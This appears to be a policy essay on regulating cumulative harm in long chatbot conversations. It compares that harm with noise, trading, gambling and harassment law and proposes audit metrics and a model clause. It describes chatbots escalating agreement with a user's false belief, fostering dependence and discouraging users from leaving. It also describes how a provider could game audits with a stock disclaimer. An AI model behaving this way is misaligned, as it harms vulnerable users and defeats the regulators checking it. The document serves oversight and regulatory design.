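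The researchers tested the screen on 30 invented conversations of 20 messages each. A parasocial relationship developed in ten, the chatbot was only sycophantic in another ten, and the other ten had neither feature. The table shows how many of each kind the screen would have blocked.

| Yes answers needed | Parasocial | Sycophantic only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
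| At least three | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| At least one | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

The perfect score in the top row is weaker evidence than it looks, because a screen that wrongly blocked one harmless conversation in ten would still have a 12% chance of letting all 20 through. Claude both wrote and judged the conversations, so the test doesn't show how the screen would handle real people's conversations. The attachment was also obvious early. The screen blocked every parasocial conversation within about three exchanges, and one after its first message, in which the user called the chatbot the only source they trusted. A relationship that takes three months to become unhealthy would be a much harder test.

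False alarms would matter more in ordinary use, where most conversations are harmless. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 involves an unhealthy attachment, and the screen catches every one but also wrongly blocks 1% of the rest. About ten of every eleven blocked conversations would then be harmless. Rewriting a reply is gentler than ending the conversation when the alarm may be false, but the researchers did not test either on users. The screen also needs about ten times as much text processing as an ordinary chatbot, although a smaller judge model might reduce that.

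Some of the false alarms would be useful to a regulator. The researchers counted it as an error when the screen blocked a sycophantic conversation, but New York and California now restrict sycophancy towards children. A provider could check separately for sycophancy and for what the screen was meant to catch, and respond differently to each.

### Which duties have evidence behind them?

Limits on use have the best evidence of benefit, though it is indirect. Zhao and colleagues found that people who gave up AI for two weeks became slightly less lonely, and the Chinese survey suggests that limits can reduce the time children say they spend on games. Neither study tested whether limiting a child to one or two hours a day on a chatbot makes the child better off. There are good reasons to refer users to crisis lines, but there is no direct evidence here that people follow the referrals. A cap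 on turns can stop errors from accumulating, but it also loses useful context.

It is easy to check whether a chatbot reminds users that it isn't human, but there is no good evidence that these reminders reduce dependence, and they may upset some of the people most at risk. A legislature that wants to keep the reminders could let providers postpone them while a user is in crisis. The provider's log would record both the crisis and the delay, so an inspector could still use the recorded times to check compliance.

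## How do other laws handle harm that builds up from permitted acts?

Lawmakers dealt with this kind of harm long before chatbots, in laws on noise, securities, gambling and harassment. A factory worker can lose his hearing over shifts in which no single hour is too loud, and a broker can drain a customer's account through trades that are each sensible on their own. In each area, lawmakers had to decide what to count, who keeps the record and how much is too much.

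| Law | What is measured | Who keeps the record | Where the threshold comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| US workplace noise limit | Loudness and hours, combined into a daily dose | The employer | A table in the regulation |
| US rules on excessive trading | Volume and cost of recommended trades, relative to the account | The brokerage firm | Past cases, which supply guide figures |
| Britain's duty on online gambling firms | Seven kinds of sign that a customer may be at risk | The gambling firm | Mostly the firm itself, under official guidance |
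| English law on harassment and coercive control | Repeated conduct and its effect on the victim | No one has to | A few words of statute, which courts interpret |

### A daily dose of noise

The American noise rule appears in eCFR's *Occupational noise exposure*, part of the government's online code of federal regulations. It allows a worker eight hours a day at 90 decibels, four hours at 95 or two hours at 100. (These are "dBA" readings, which give less weight to pitches that people hear poorly.) Every extra 5 dBA halves the permitted time. AIHA's *Allowable Exposure Time*, a calculator from an American association of workplace health specialists, gives the formula for the permitted hours *T* at noise level *L*:

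T = 8 / 2^((L − 90)/5)

Most shifts mix louder and quieter periods. The employer divides the hours at each level, *C*, by the hours permitted at that level, then adds up the fractions. The result is a dose *D*, as a percentage of the daily limit:

D = 100 × Σ(C/T)

Suppose a worker spends three hours beside a machine at 95 dBA and four hours elsewhere at 90 dBA. The rule permits four hours at 95 dBA, so the first period uses up 75% of the limit. It permits eight hours at 90 dBA, so the second uses up 50%. The total is 125%, which exceeds the limit, although the rule would allow either period alone. The employer must then reduce the noise or the worker's time in it as far as feasible, and provide ear protection if that isn't enough.

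Other duties start at half the limit, which the rule calls the action level. If a worker's dose may reach that level, the employer must measure it with calibrated instruments. Workers may watch the measurements, and the employer must give the results to those at or above the action level. The employer must keep the measurements for two years and show them on request to workers, former workers and the government.

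Workers at the action level also get a hearing test at the start and another every year. If a worker's hearing has worsened by an average of 10 decibels at three specified pitches, the employer must tell the worker within 21 days and provide or improve ear protection, unless a physician decides that the change is not work-related. Each result is compared with the worker's own earlier hearing, so no one has to decide how well people in general should hear. The tests matter because the dose starts again from zero each day, so an employer could legally expose someone to 99% of the limit every working day for 30 years.

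The threshold dates back to at least May 1969, when a federal rule reproduced by CustomsMobile used the same table of hours and decibels. The National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, a federal research body, recommends a stricter limit of 85 dBA for eight hours and halves the allowed time for every 3 dBA above that, as AIHA shows. By that formula, the same measurements from the example shift come to 537% of the limit instead of 125%.

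A legislator could use the same arithmetic for chatbots. If a law allowed 20 unprompted compliments a day or five invitations to keep talking, a chatbot that gave 15 compliments and two invitations would use 75% of the first limit and 40% of the second. The total would be 115%, which would break the law. These limits are invented, and there is currently no research from which to set better ones.

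There is no agreed unit, either. A decibel reading means much the same whether it comes from a drill or a fan, but the remark "you've understood something others miss" is harmless to a student who has just solved an equation and dangerous to someone who believes he has been chosen to save the world. The formula also assumes that more is always worse, but in the trial by Kirk and colleagues, the closest thing to a dose experiment on chatbots, attachment peaked at a moderate level of relationship-seeking.

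Adding up exposure also leaves out the order of events. The noise formula gives 125% whichever period comes first, and a quiet hour never reduces the total. In the smart meter conversation, the order was most of the problem, because the chatbot mentioned the contrary evidence once at the start and then dropped it. If it had returned to that evidence before drafting the letter, it might have undone some of the effect of its earlier replies, but a running total of agreement would not have shown the improvement.

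The action level and the yearly comparison are easier to apply to chatbots because neither depends on having a unit of flattery. A rule could require a provider to look more closely at a conversation well before anything unlawful happens, and to compare the chatbot's later replies with its earlier ones.

### Many reasonable trades

Brokers who charge by the trade earn more when their customers trade more, even if the customers lose money. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted the current rule on excessive trading in 2019, and eCFR's *Regulation best interest* contains the text. A broker who recommends a series of trades must have reasonable grounds to think that they are not too many and that together they serve the customer, even if each trade would be justified "when viewed in isolation". Of the four precedents, this wording comes closest to what a regulator of long conversations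 needs.

FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 18-13* (2018) explains two calculations that help show when trading is excessive. (FINRA is a private body that regulates American brokerage firms under the SEC's oversight.) Turnover is the value of all purchases divided by the average amount invested. The cost-to-equity ratio is the return the account would have to earn just to pay commissions and other costs.

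Take an account that averages $50,000 over a year, with no borrowed money. The broker recommends purchases worth $400,000 in total, and the customer pays $12,000 in costs:

Turnover = 400,000 / 50,000 = 8

Cost-to-equity = 12,000 / 50,000 = 24%

The broker has in effect replaced the whole account eight times, and the customer needs a 24% return to break even. If the sales were worth about as much as the purchases, the costs were only 1.5% of the money traded. A customer who looked at the paperwork for one trade would probably see nothing wrong.

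FINRA says that a turnover of 6 or a cost-to-equity ratio above 20% generally indicates excessive trading. These figures come from decades of court and disciplinary decisions. The account in the example exceeds both, but the outcome still depends on the customer's aims and resources. Tribunals have found a turnover of 3.21 and a cost-to-equity ratio of 8.7% excessive for customers with conservative aims. In 1989, a disciplinary panel accepted a turnover of 9.6 for customers who wanted highly speculative investments and could afford to lose. Under a fixed limit of 6, the broker in that case would have been punished, while a broker who reached 5.9 with a pensioner's savings would have escaped.

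Regulators also had to decide how much responsibility a customer bears after agreeing to every trade. Under its rule, FINRA had to prove that the broker controlled the account, either formally or because the customer couldn't judge the advice and routinely followed it. In 2018, FINRA proposed dropping this requirement, arguing that it effectively made customers admit they lacked sophistication and gave unscrupulous brokers a defence. The SEC's regulation, which brokers have had to follow since June 2020, has no such requirement.

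The regulation still applies only to trades the broker recommended. IRI's *Overview of Reg BI* (2022), a trade body's summary, notes that it does not cover trades customers choose for themselves and creates no general duty to monitor an account.

According to FINRA's *Order Accepting Offer of Settlement* (2026), two brokers at the New York firm Reid & Rudiger repeatedly recommended shares in well-known companies and then recommended replacing them, usually one to three months later. Customers generally paid 2–4% on each purchase and again on each sale, plus a $99 charge. FINRA found excessive trading in 20 accounts over nearly six years, with turnover of up to 17.33. One account would have needed a return of 111.59% a year to break even. In fifteen of the accounts, customers paid about $2.05 million in costs and lost about $2.0 million, which suggests that the losses came mostly from the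 costs rather than the choice of shares.

The firm recorded every trade and its cost, so FINRA could calculate the ratios years later, but the two supervisors had never done so. The firm's written procedures mentioned both ratios but didn't explain how to calculate them or what figure should cause concern, and neither supervisor asked for the available reports on unusual accounts.

FINRA expelled the firm and barred both brokers. It also suspended the two supervisors from supervisory roles for three months and fined them $5,000 each. None of them admitted or denied the findings. By then the trading had been over for more than two and a half years, and the firm's registration had already ended.

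ThinkAdvisor's *Branch Manager Suspended at Firm Accused of Widespread Churning* (2026) reports that a manager at another firm, Spartan, failed to supervise trading that cost 114 accounts nearly $10 million. FINRA ordered firms and brokers to pay back only about $15 million across all its cases in 2025, according to a law firm's analysis in ThinkAdvisor (2026). Good ratios make excessive trading easier to prove, but someone has to calculate them early enough to limit the losses.

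For chatbots, the most useful idea here is to judge the series by what the company contributed. An auditor could separate what the chatbot offered from what the user requested, and the user would not have to prove that he was under its influence. The chatbot acted unprompted when it told the 15-year-old with the birthday-party trouble to come back whenever she needed to talk. But the man asked for the complaint about the smart meter, so a rule limited to unprompted suggestions would probably miss the most consequential reply in his conversation.

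Agreement is also harder to attribute to one party than a stock tip. A broker can usually say whether he or the customer first suggested a purchase. In a long conversation, the user hints at an idea, the chatbot develops it, and the user returns with a stronger version, so by the tenth turn the idea has come partly from each of them.

The ratios don't transfer to chatbots. The customer pays the commission, so cost-to-equity measures part of the harm directly, and the account's value provides a natural scale. A compliment in itself takes nothing from the user, and the provider has no figure for how many friends the user had at the start or how firmly he believed in the meter. But an auditor could use a count of unprompted praise the way tribunals use the guide figures, treating a high count as a reason to read the conversation closely and basing the decision on what the reading shows.

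### Gambling firms and early signs of harm

British law gives gambling firms a duty to intervene, even though the customer makes every bet. The Gambling Commission's *Remote customer interaction* requires online gambling firms to monitor customers from when they open an account, act on signs of harm and evaluate whether the action worked. A firm that breaches these requirements can lose its licence.

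Gambling firms must watch for signs of harm in at least seven areas: how much customers spend, the pattern of their spending, the time they spend, how they gamble, what they tell the firm, how they use tools such as deposit limits, and account problems such as failed payments. The Gambling Commission's *Customer interaction guidance* (2022) gives examples such as increasingly long sessions, overnight gambling, chasing losses and frequent complaints about not winning. Responses range from a pop-up message, through phone calls and compulsory spending limits, to closing the account. The firm must act more strongly if a mild response fails, and must start with a strong one if the signs are already serious.

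The Commission doesn't say how many overnight sessions are too many. Each firm decides which signs are "strong" enough to require automatic action. A person must then review the case, and the customer can contest the decision. The firm keeps records of its actions and must make them available to staff who deal with the same customer later.

Some research supports the choice of warning signs. For *Remote Gambling Research* (2017), PwC sent a standard questionnaire on problem gambling to more than 160,000 customers of four online firms and matched the answers of about 10,000 respondents to their account records, using over 200 measures of how they played. Only about 6% responded, so the sample may not be representative. Still, chatbot providers could do the same with a questionnaire on dependence, which would give a regulator a far better basis than intuition for choosing warning signs.

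Fixed thresholds have taken much longer to set, even though money is much easier to count than emotional reliance on a chatbot. When the Gambling Commission strengthened the duty, it left a later consultation to set the spending levels at which firms must assess customers' finances. It decided only in July 2026 to phase in financial risk assessments for high-spending online gamblers (Dawson, 2026, *Gambling Commission confirms introduction of financial risk assessments*).

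Three recent settlements show what the Gambling Commission can enforce without a universal threshold. Its *Paddy Power Betfair Public Statement* (2025) describes systems that were not sensitive enough to overnight play and rapid spending. One customer placed more than 300 bets, worth £20,000 in total, in a session of 7 hours and 46 minutes. The company recognised this behaviour as a sign of harm only when the customer's losses later triggered a review. The group paid £2 million.

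Betfred's online operator paid £900,000. After its system flagged a customer for review, it would not flag them again for seven days, according to the Gambling Commission's *Petfre (Gibraltar) Limited Public Statement* (2026). When one customer passed a deposit limit, staff contacted them but decided to do nothing more. The customer lost another £17,900 within 24 hours. The company had also never clearly defined what it counted as strong signs of harm.

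QuinnBet had defined them but relied on staff to suspend accounts by hand. The Gambling Commission's *QuinnBet (Gibraltar) Limited Public Statement* (2026) reports that QuinnBet's algorithm failed to flag a customer who placed about 4,800 bets in one day, an average of one every 18 seconds, and 7,000 the next. When the system flagged a customer for time spent playing, reviewers looked at the customer's finances and chose to "continue to monitor". They did not routinely read earlier reviews of the same customer. QuinnBet paid £609,104, partly for separate failures in its anti-money-laundering controls.

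The Commission did not have to prove in any of these cases that a customer was addicted. It compared what the firm could see with what the firm did and when. A chatbot regulator could do the same, for example by asking what a provider did after a user wrote on three nights that he had stopped seeing his friends. A chatbot safety system that reviews each alert without the previous ones would repeat QuinnBet's mistake, and one that sends no further alerts for a week after an alert would repeat Betfred's.

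It is much less clear that the duty reduces harm. SBC News' *GambleAware study recognises deep contrasts of UK online gambling* (2021) reports that about 4% of online accounts received personal contact from staff about safer gambling, as did about 36% of those that lost more than £2,000 in the year. NatCen's *Patterns of Play* (2023) dates the account data to the year from July 2018, before the present version of the duty. The figures also do not measure whether anyone gambled less after being contacted.

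The settlements suggest that companies are slow to learn from others' failures. In all three, the Commission counted its earlier published warnings about similar failures elsewhere against the company. Betfred's operator had also paid an earlier penalty of £2.87 million, partly for social responsibility failures, according to Money Laundering Bulletin's *Betfred and Oddsking operator fined UK£2.9m for core AML failings*. SBC News' *Betfred asserts plan in action after 900k Gambling Commission settlement* (2026) reports that enforcement has been quieter in 2026 than in the previous four years and suggests a change of leadership at the Commission as a possible reason. The drop in cases therefore doesn't show that firms are behaving better.

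The Betfred settlement came two years after the inspection that led to it. A chatbot provider might replace its model several times in that time, so a regulator could be punishing the provider for a system that no one can test any more.

The gambling rules require firms to compare the number of customers they contact with published rates of problem gambling, to check that they are contacting at least that many. The comparison doesn't reveal which customers a firm has missed, but it makes a very low number hard to defend. A similar rule might work for chatbots. If about 0.15% of weekly users show heightened emotional attachment, as OpenAI has estimated for ChatGPT, a provider that responded to only one user in 100,000 would have to explain why it responded to so few. But no independent body publishes such a rate for chatbots, and a provider could lower its own estimate by changing how it defines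 heightened attachment.

The gambling model also depends on signs that are fairly easy to read, such as failed deposits. Heavy chatbot use is harder to interpret because it could mean dependence, a thesis deadline or insomnia. To tell these apart, a provider would have to analyse what people confide, which is more intrusive than counting bets. Neither gambling companies nor chatbot providers see a person's total exposure. Bournemouth University's *Gambling in the UK* notes that gamblers commonly hold accounts with several brands, and a chatbot user can just as easily open another app.

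### Harassment and coercive control

In English criminal law, the Protection from Harassment Act 1997 prohibits a course of conduct that amounts to harassing someone if the offender knows, or ought to know, that it does. The offender ought to know if a reasonable person with the same information would think the conduct amounted to harassment. Harassment includes causing alarm or distress, and conduct includes speech. When there is one victim, a course of conduct requires at least two occasions. The Act does not set a dose, a ratio or a list of signs.

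Section 76 of the Serious Crime Act 2015 deals with controlling or coercive behaviour between partners, former partners and relatives. The behaviour must be repeated or continuous and have a serious effect on the victim, who must either fear violence on at least two occasions or suffer serious alarm or distress that has a substantial adverse effect on their usual day-to-day activities. Here too, it is enough that the offender ought to have known the behaviour would have this effect. A man who asks where his wife is going, looks after the bank cards and dislikes her sister may have done nothing criminal on any one day, but a jury can convict him for the combined effect of these things on her.

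Parliament required at least two occasions for harassment and left most of the rest of the definition to the courts. In *Lau v DPP* (2000), judges held that incidents are less likely to form a course of conduct if they are few and far apart. In *Majrowski* (2006), the House of Lords distinguished conduct that is merely unattractive from conduct that is oppressive and unacceptable. No one has to keep a record, so prosecutors depend on the victim's account, saved messages and other witnesses. Victims of harassment can also sue.

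A company can be liable for harassment even when a computer sends the messages. In *Ferguson v British Gas* (2009), a woman who had changed supplier kept receiving bills for gas she didn't owe, with threats to cut off her supply and report her to credit agencies. British Gas tried to have her claim dismissed before trial, arguing among other things that she should have taken the letters less seriously because a computer had generated them. The Court of Appeal rejected that argument because people had programmed the system and fed it information, and it let the claim go ahead without deciding whether she had been harassed.

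A chatbot provider could hardly blame its software after that decision, but neither harassment nor coercive control fits most harmful conversations. A provider can't commit coercive control because it is not the user's partner or relative. Harassment law mainly protects people who want the conduct to stop. The man with the smart meter welcomed every reply, and the girl with the birthday-party trouble would probably have said that the chatbot was the only one being nice to her. Some victims of coercive control also defend the person who controls them, but the prosecution still has to prove fear, or serious alarm or distress.

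The test of effect is more promising than the offences themselves. "A substantial adverse effect on usual day-to-day activities" would cover a teenager who gives up sleep, schoolwork and friends for a chatbot, without anyone having to diagnose dependence. It also avoids the problem of units, because a court can consider how the whole history affected one person. But someone has to prove the effect and that the chatbot caused it. A court can hear from the teenager, her parents and her school, but an auditor with 10,000 transcripts can't, so this kind of rule would mostly apply after serious harm, one case at a time.

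"Ought to know" would also need adapting. A person who sends 40 messages knows he has sent them, whereas a provider may store millions of conversations that no employee has read. If the law treated the provider as knowing everything on its servers, the provider would have to monitor everyone to protect itself. If the law counted only what employees had read as knowledge, the provider would do best to read nothing. A legislator could instead hold the provider responsible for what its safety systems had flagged and for what a reasonable provider would have set them to detect.

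## How can a rule about a whole conversation be written precisely?

Proposals for chatbot laws often name a harmful pattern without defining it. In *Protecting the Public from Chatbot Harms*, Oduro (2026), a policy manager at the research organisation Data & Society, asks American states to require "time-based downshifts" that make conversations less intense, and to restrict designs that encourage dependence, including "prolonged emotional looping and discouraging disengagement". These harmful patterns are easy to recognise in general, but two inspectors with the same transcript could disagree about when a conversation began to loop, and about whether the chatbot or the user kept it going.

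An inspector needs a clause that settles nine things. The table works through them for "discouraging disengagement", with invented numbers.

| Part of the clause | Question it settles | Example |
|---|---|---|
| System covered | Which products does the rule apply to? | Any chatbot open to the public for general conversation |
| Starting condition | When does the duty begin? | The user says they want to stop |
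| Unit | What does the inspector count? | One attempt to leave |
| Observable event | What does the inspector look for? | A reply that asks the user to stay or expresses hurt |
| Time window | How long does the duty last? | That turn and the next two |
| Threshold | How many events make one unit a failure? | One |
| Permitted share of failures | How many units may fail? | 1% of attempts to leave, per quarter |
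| Exceptions | When does the duty not apply? | The user has just mentioned suicide |
| Accepted evidence | What can prove a failure? | Test conversations and the provider's logs |

The threshold sets what counts as a failure within one unit, and the permitted share sets what proportion of units may fail. Here an attempt to leave counts as a failure if the chatbot makes even one plea to stay, but the provider breaks the rule only if more than 1% of attempts fail. Without a permitted share, one failure among millions of attempts would put the provider in breach. The exception exists because a chatbot is right to ask a suicidal user to wait for a crisis number.

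A few words can decide whether a law covers the most popular products. Fraser, Szczuka and Ciriello (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intimacy*, compare how two early laws exclude productivity tools. New York's law excludes tools "primarily designed and marketed for" productivity work, and California's excludes those "used only for" it. People also use ChatGPT for other things, so California's law appears to cover it, but it is unclear whether New York's does.

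### Measuring the three harms

To measure escalating validation, a reviewer can score how far each reply endorses a false claim. A reply scores 0 if it disputes the claim, 1 if it neither disputes nor supports it, 2 if it treats the claim as plausible and 3 if it treats the claim as true. The simplest measure of escalation is then:

Rise = average score of the last three replies − average score of the first three

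In the smart meter conversation, the first reply disputes the man's suspicion, the next four don't address it, and the letter treats it as true. The scores are 0, 1, 1, 1, 1 and 3, so the average rises by one point, from 0.67 for the first three replies to 1.67 for the last three. A stricter reviewer might give 2 to the advice about keeping the bed by the far wall and to the explanation of how to weaken the signal. The averages would then be 1 and 2, which is still a rise of one point.

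A chatbot that blamed the meter from the first reply would score 3 throughout and show no rise, so a rule needs a ceiling on the score as well as a limit on the rise. Comparing only the start and end of a conversation would also miss a chatbot that endorsed the claim for 20 turns in the middle and then backed away from it. An auditor can catch this by using the highest average over any three consecutive replies instead of the average over the last three.

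A chatbot should sometimes change its position. If the man sent an electrician's report showing that his meter hums loudly at night, the chatbot should take his complaint more seriously than it did at first. In a test, the auditor can rule out justified changes by choosing a claim that is clearly false and giving the chatbot no new evidence for it.

To measure drift, an auditor sends the same message with no history and again after *n* turns:

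Drift after *n* turns = failure rate after *n* turns − failure rate with no history

Suppose a chatbot mishandles 4% of a set of messages about self-harm when each one opens a conversation, but 11% when the same messages follow 50 turns of other talk. That increase of seven percentage points would break a rule that allows an increase of at most three.

A provider could meet the limit by making its chatbot fail more often at the start. If the failure rate is 9% early in a conversation and 11% later, the difference is only two points, but no user is safer. The rule therefore also needs a ceiling on the later rate. The limit should apply only to increases in failures, so that it doesn't penalise a chatbot for becoming safer over a conversation.

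The drafter also has to specify the conversation history. In tests by Lu and colleagues, emotional conversations moved models further from their usual character than coding did, so 50 turns about spreadsheets would be an easy test. The value of *n* matters too, because comparing turn 50 with turn 10 would have missed most of the early decline that Salmani and Lewis measured. The right answer to the test message must also be the same with and without the history, so the test can't ask about medication doses after ten turns in which the user expresses despair.

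Dependence needs three separate measures, because it involves the chatbot's conduct, the person's use and the person's life. The chatbot's conduct is visible in the text. "Emotional looping", for example, could mean that a user expresses the same distress in at least five of ten consecutive turns and the chatbot never suggests anything outside the chat, such as calling a friend or seeing a doctor. For a "downshift", the drafter has to specify what should decrease, which could be the number of unprompted personal questions. An inspector could count these before and after the first hour.

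A provider can find patterns of use in its logs. A rule could flag people who chat between midnight and 5 a.m. on at least four nights a week, but it would also flag nurses on night shifts. The provider could use such a pattern as a reason to ask the user a question, but it would be a poor definition of a breach.

A questionnaire is the most direct way to find out whether people have lost sleep, dropped friends or tried and failed to cut down. The provider could send one to a random sample of users, but a high score alone wouldn't show that the chatbot was the cause. The results would be more useful to a regulator if the provider added the questionnaire to experiments in which it already gives randomly chosen users different versions of the chatbot. If one version left more people unable to cut down, the regulator would have a good reason to investigate it.

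### Patterns that software can check

All these measures depend on someone marking events in a transcript. Software can then check whether the events came in the required order. Engineers run such checks on safety-critical systems using linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences, with operators for "always", "eventually" and "until". *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) uses it to audit AI systems. A language model labels what happens at each step, and separate software compares the sequence of labels with the rule.

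The simplest pattern is "never", as in "the chatbot never claims that it will suffer if the user leaves". One such claim breaks the rule, and nothing the chatbot does later can undo the breach.

A second pattern requires a response "within *k* turns". Legal drafters often leave out the number. If a law requires a referral to "follow" every mention of suicide, the referral could be due in the same reply, in the next one or at any later time. Alamdari and colleagues give the example of a company that must eventually pay every valid invoice. The company complies whether it pays at once or months later, so an auditor can never prove a breach from records that end on a particular date. With a deadline, the auditor could prove a breach once the deadline had passed without payment.

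A third pattern limits an event to "at most *m* times in any *w* turns", for instance at most two unprompted invitations to keep talking in any ten turns. The word "any" matters because a rule applied separately to turns 1–10 and turns 11–20 would allow four invitations in a row, from turn 9 to turn 12.

Rules that count events are slightly more complex to write than the other patterns. Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues (2026) explain in *SoK*, a review of formal methods for fact-checking, that a simple temporal logic can express the requirement that a drift alarm goes off within *k* steps, but not a rate over a moving window. When the numbers are small, a drafter can instead list every forbidden combination. For example, a third invitation within ten turns means one in the present turn and two in the previous nine, and those two can fall in 36 different pairs of turns. A program with a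 counter can check the same rule more easily.

Kekatos and colleagues also observe that legal duties already work as specifications, although legislators don't write them in a specification language. None of the 121 works they reviewed directly applied a formal method to a regulatory duty. They suggest starting with a single audit duty from the EU's Digital Services Act and translating all of it into a form a machine can check.

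A duty to return to the evidence against a false claim would look like this in bounded temporal logic, which adds deadlines to the operators:

□(*p* → ◇[0,2] *q*)

Here *p* means the user states the claim as true, and *q* means the chatbot gives the evidence against it. The square means "always", the arrow means "if … then", and the diamond with [0,2] means "in this turn or one of the next two". So whenever the user states the claim, the chatbot must give the evidence against it no later than two turns afterwards. The table applies the formula to an invented transcript of ten turns.

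| Turn | User states the claim (*p*) | Chatbot gives the evidence (*q*) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | Yes | No duty yet |
| 2 | Yes | No | Evidence due by turn 4 |
| 3 | No | Yes | Deadline met |
| 4 | Yes | No | Evidence due by turn 6 |
| 5 | No | No | Still due |
| 6 | No | Yes | Deadline met |
| 7 | Yes | No | Evidence due by turn 9 |
| 8 | No | No | Still due |
| 9 | No | No | Deadline missed |
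| 10 | Yes | No | Evidence due by turn 12 |

The chatbot breaks the rule at turn 9. The last deadline is undecided because the transcript ends before turn 12. Alamdari and colleagues therefore use three verdicts: satisfied, violated, and undecided. Their basic software treats a rule as permanently violated after the first breach, but another version resets and continues, so an auditor can count the breaches.

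An auditor could instead give a language model the whole transcript and ask whether the chatbot complied. Alamdari and colleagues found that models get worse at this as the related events move further apart and as the number of rules grows. When models only labelled the events and software used the labels to check compliance, even small models did at least as well as the most advanced models judging alone. This result is encouraging for audits of long conversations, where the relevant turns may be hundreds of messages apart.

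However, the experiments used records of AI agents delivering packages, cooking in a text game and taking measurements with a thermometer. It is much easier to tell whether a package has arrived than whether a chatbot has given "the evidence against" a belief. The proof that the software never reports a false breach also assumes every label is correct, and the logic can't fix a wrong one.

A formula like this one allows no failures, so the permitted share of failures has to be specified separately. *Shielded Trajectory Sampling for Personalized Relational Safety in Conversational AI* (Picano and Niyato, 2026) combines a sequence rule with a probability. It divides a person's relationship with a chatbot into five stages: using it as a tool, attributing thoughts and feelings to it, adapting to its apparent social role, becoming attached to it in daily life, and replacing human relationships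 with it. The designer chooses the stage at which harm begins, a number of turns *L* and a tolerated probability δ. Before each reply, the software rules out any type of response after which it could not keep the risk of reaching a harmful stage in the next *L* turns at or below δ. It checks this against several models of how the user might react, and the worst case has to pass.

The three settings correspond closely to a clause's threshold, time window and permitted share. But the tolerance, δ, covers only one stretch of *L* turns. If δ is 1% and every stretch carries that full risk, the chance of reaching a harmful stage within 50 successive stretches is 1 − 0.99^50, or nearly 40%. A legal limit on failures must therefore specify the period it covers.

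Picano and Niyato tested their method on simulated users. The software has to infer the stage from cues in the person's messages, and the risk it calculates depends on assumptions about how people respond to different replies. Such a tool might help a provider design a safer chatbot, but an inspector who relied on it to prove a breach would first have to show that the provider's model of its users was right.

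### A clause and four ways around it

The following clause is illustrative, and all its numbers are invented. It turns the formula into a legal duty.

> 1. This clause applies to any chatbot that the public can use for open-ended conversation.
> 2. When a user asserts a claim on the regulator's published list of false health claims, the chatbot must give the main evidence against it in that turn or one of the next two.
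> 3. A session fails if the chatbot misses this deadline more than once.
> 4. In each quarter, no more than 5% of the sessions in which users assert a listed claim may fail.
> 5. The duty pauses while a user is expressing suicidal thoughts.
> 6. The regulator may rely on test conversations and on the provider's logs.

The ten-turn transcript contains one missed deadline, so that session would pass. A user who repeated a claim in 40 consecutive turns would hear the evidence against it at least 13 times. He might change his mind, or he might switch to a more agreeable chatbot. A regulator should therefore test the rule's numbers on people before putting them into law.

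**Split sessions.** The man with the smart meter begins with a question and then describes his nights. He states outright that the meter has harmed him only in his last message, when he asks for the letter. The chatbot then has two more turns in which to give the evidence, but he takes the letter and leaves. Even if the regulator has put smart meters on its list, the session passes. Someone who makes the same claim in one short session every night for a month would never hear the evidence either. The drafter can respond by counting across sessions:

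> 3. The regulator counts missed deadlines for each user and claim across all sessions over 30 days. The case fails at the second miss. An unmet deadline carries over to the user's next session. The chatbot must give the evidence in the same reply if the user asks for help acting on the claim, or if the provider keeps no memory between sessions.

Paragraph 4 then refers to cases instead of sessions. The last sentence deals with the letter and also means that no provider has to start remembering its users to comply.

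**Persistent memory.** After the man's first conversation, the provider's software might store the note "smart meter causes his insomnia". In the spring he asks where to put his baby's cot, and the chatbot tells him to avoid the wall with the meter. He hasn't stated the claim in this conversation, so the duty never begins. Paragraph 2 needs two more sentences:

> A stored note counts as the user's statement whenever the chatbot relies on it. A provider that stores a listed claim must store the evidence against that claim in the same note.

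An inspector can check whether the chatbot relied on a note by asking the same question about the cot from a second account without the note.

**Requested role-play.** A novelist asks for a story in which smart meters slowly poison a town. Under the clause, the chatbot would have to interrupt the plot every few turns to explain that they don't. An exception for fiction is reasonable, but a broad one would be easy to exploit. Many companion chatbots always play a character, so their providers could call every conversation fiction. A user could also ask the chatbot to play a doctor who agrees with him about his own meter, and then follow the doctor's advice. A narrower exception would read:

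> 5. The duty pauses while a user is expressing suicidal thoughts, and in fiction the user has asked for. It resumes when the user applies the claim to their own life. A letter the user intends to send is not fiction.

People use stories to talk about themselves, and a chatbot will sometimes misjudge a story about a husband whose wife doesn't believe him. The 5% allowance covers some of these mistakes.

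**Training to the test.** A provider that knows the list of claims can train its chatbot to recite one sentence whenever a user mentions any of them. "Research has found no such effect, but here is your letter" would meet every deadline, and the chatbot could go on agreeing with every false claim that isn't on the list. The regulator could publish a description of the kinds of claim covered, with examples, and keep its test claims secret. It would also have to measure endorsement, so that a stock sentence isn't enough. Paragraph 2 would refer to claims "of a kind that the regulator has described", and the clause would gain a paragraph:

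> 7. The regulator replaces its secret test claims after each audit. In each test conversation, the average endorsement score of any three consecutive replies must be no higher than 1.5 and no more than half a point above the average of the first three. A conversation that breaks either limit counts as a failed case.

The smart meter conversation would fail both limits, with an average of 1.67 over its last three replies and a rise of one point. If providers object that they can't comply with a secret list, the regulator can answer that the duty itself is public and that it will test only claims on which the published medical evidence is clear.

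### Precise rules or broad standards?

The four revisions more than doubled the length of the clause, and it still covers only false health claims. A legislature could write one sentence instead: "A provider must take reasonable care that its chatbot does not strengthen users' false beliefs." Lawyers call the detailed clause a rule because it specifies what the law requires before anyone acts. They call the single sentence a standard because a court or regulator works out afterwards what it requires.

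Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) treats the choice between the two largely as a question of cost. A rule usually costs more to create, while a standard usually costs more each time a company interprets it to plan its conduct or a court interprets it to judge that conduct. As an invented example, suppose a rule costs $2 million to write and $100 to apply to each disputed conversation, while a standard costs $200,000 to write and $1,000 to apply. The rule becomes cheaper overall after 2,000 disputed conversations. Chatbots hold so many conversations that the cost of applying the law could easily outweigh the cost of writing it.

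That argument is strongest where much the same situation keeps recurring, such as when a user mentions suicide and the chatbot either gives a crisis line or doesn't. It is weaker for cases like a teenager withdrawing from her friends over six months, because no two are alike and a drafter can't anticipate them all. A good rule on escalating validation is also unusually hard to write at present, because someone would first have to find out how many corrections help and how much endorsement does harm.

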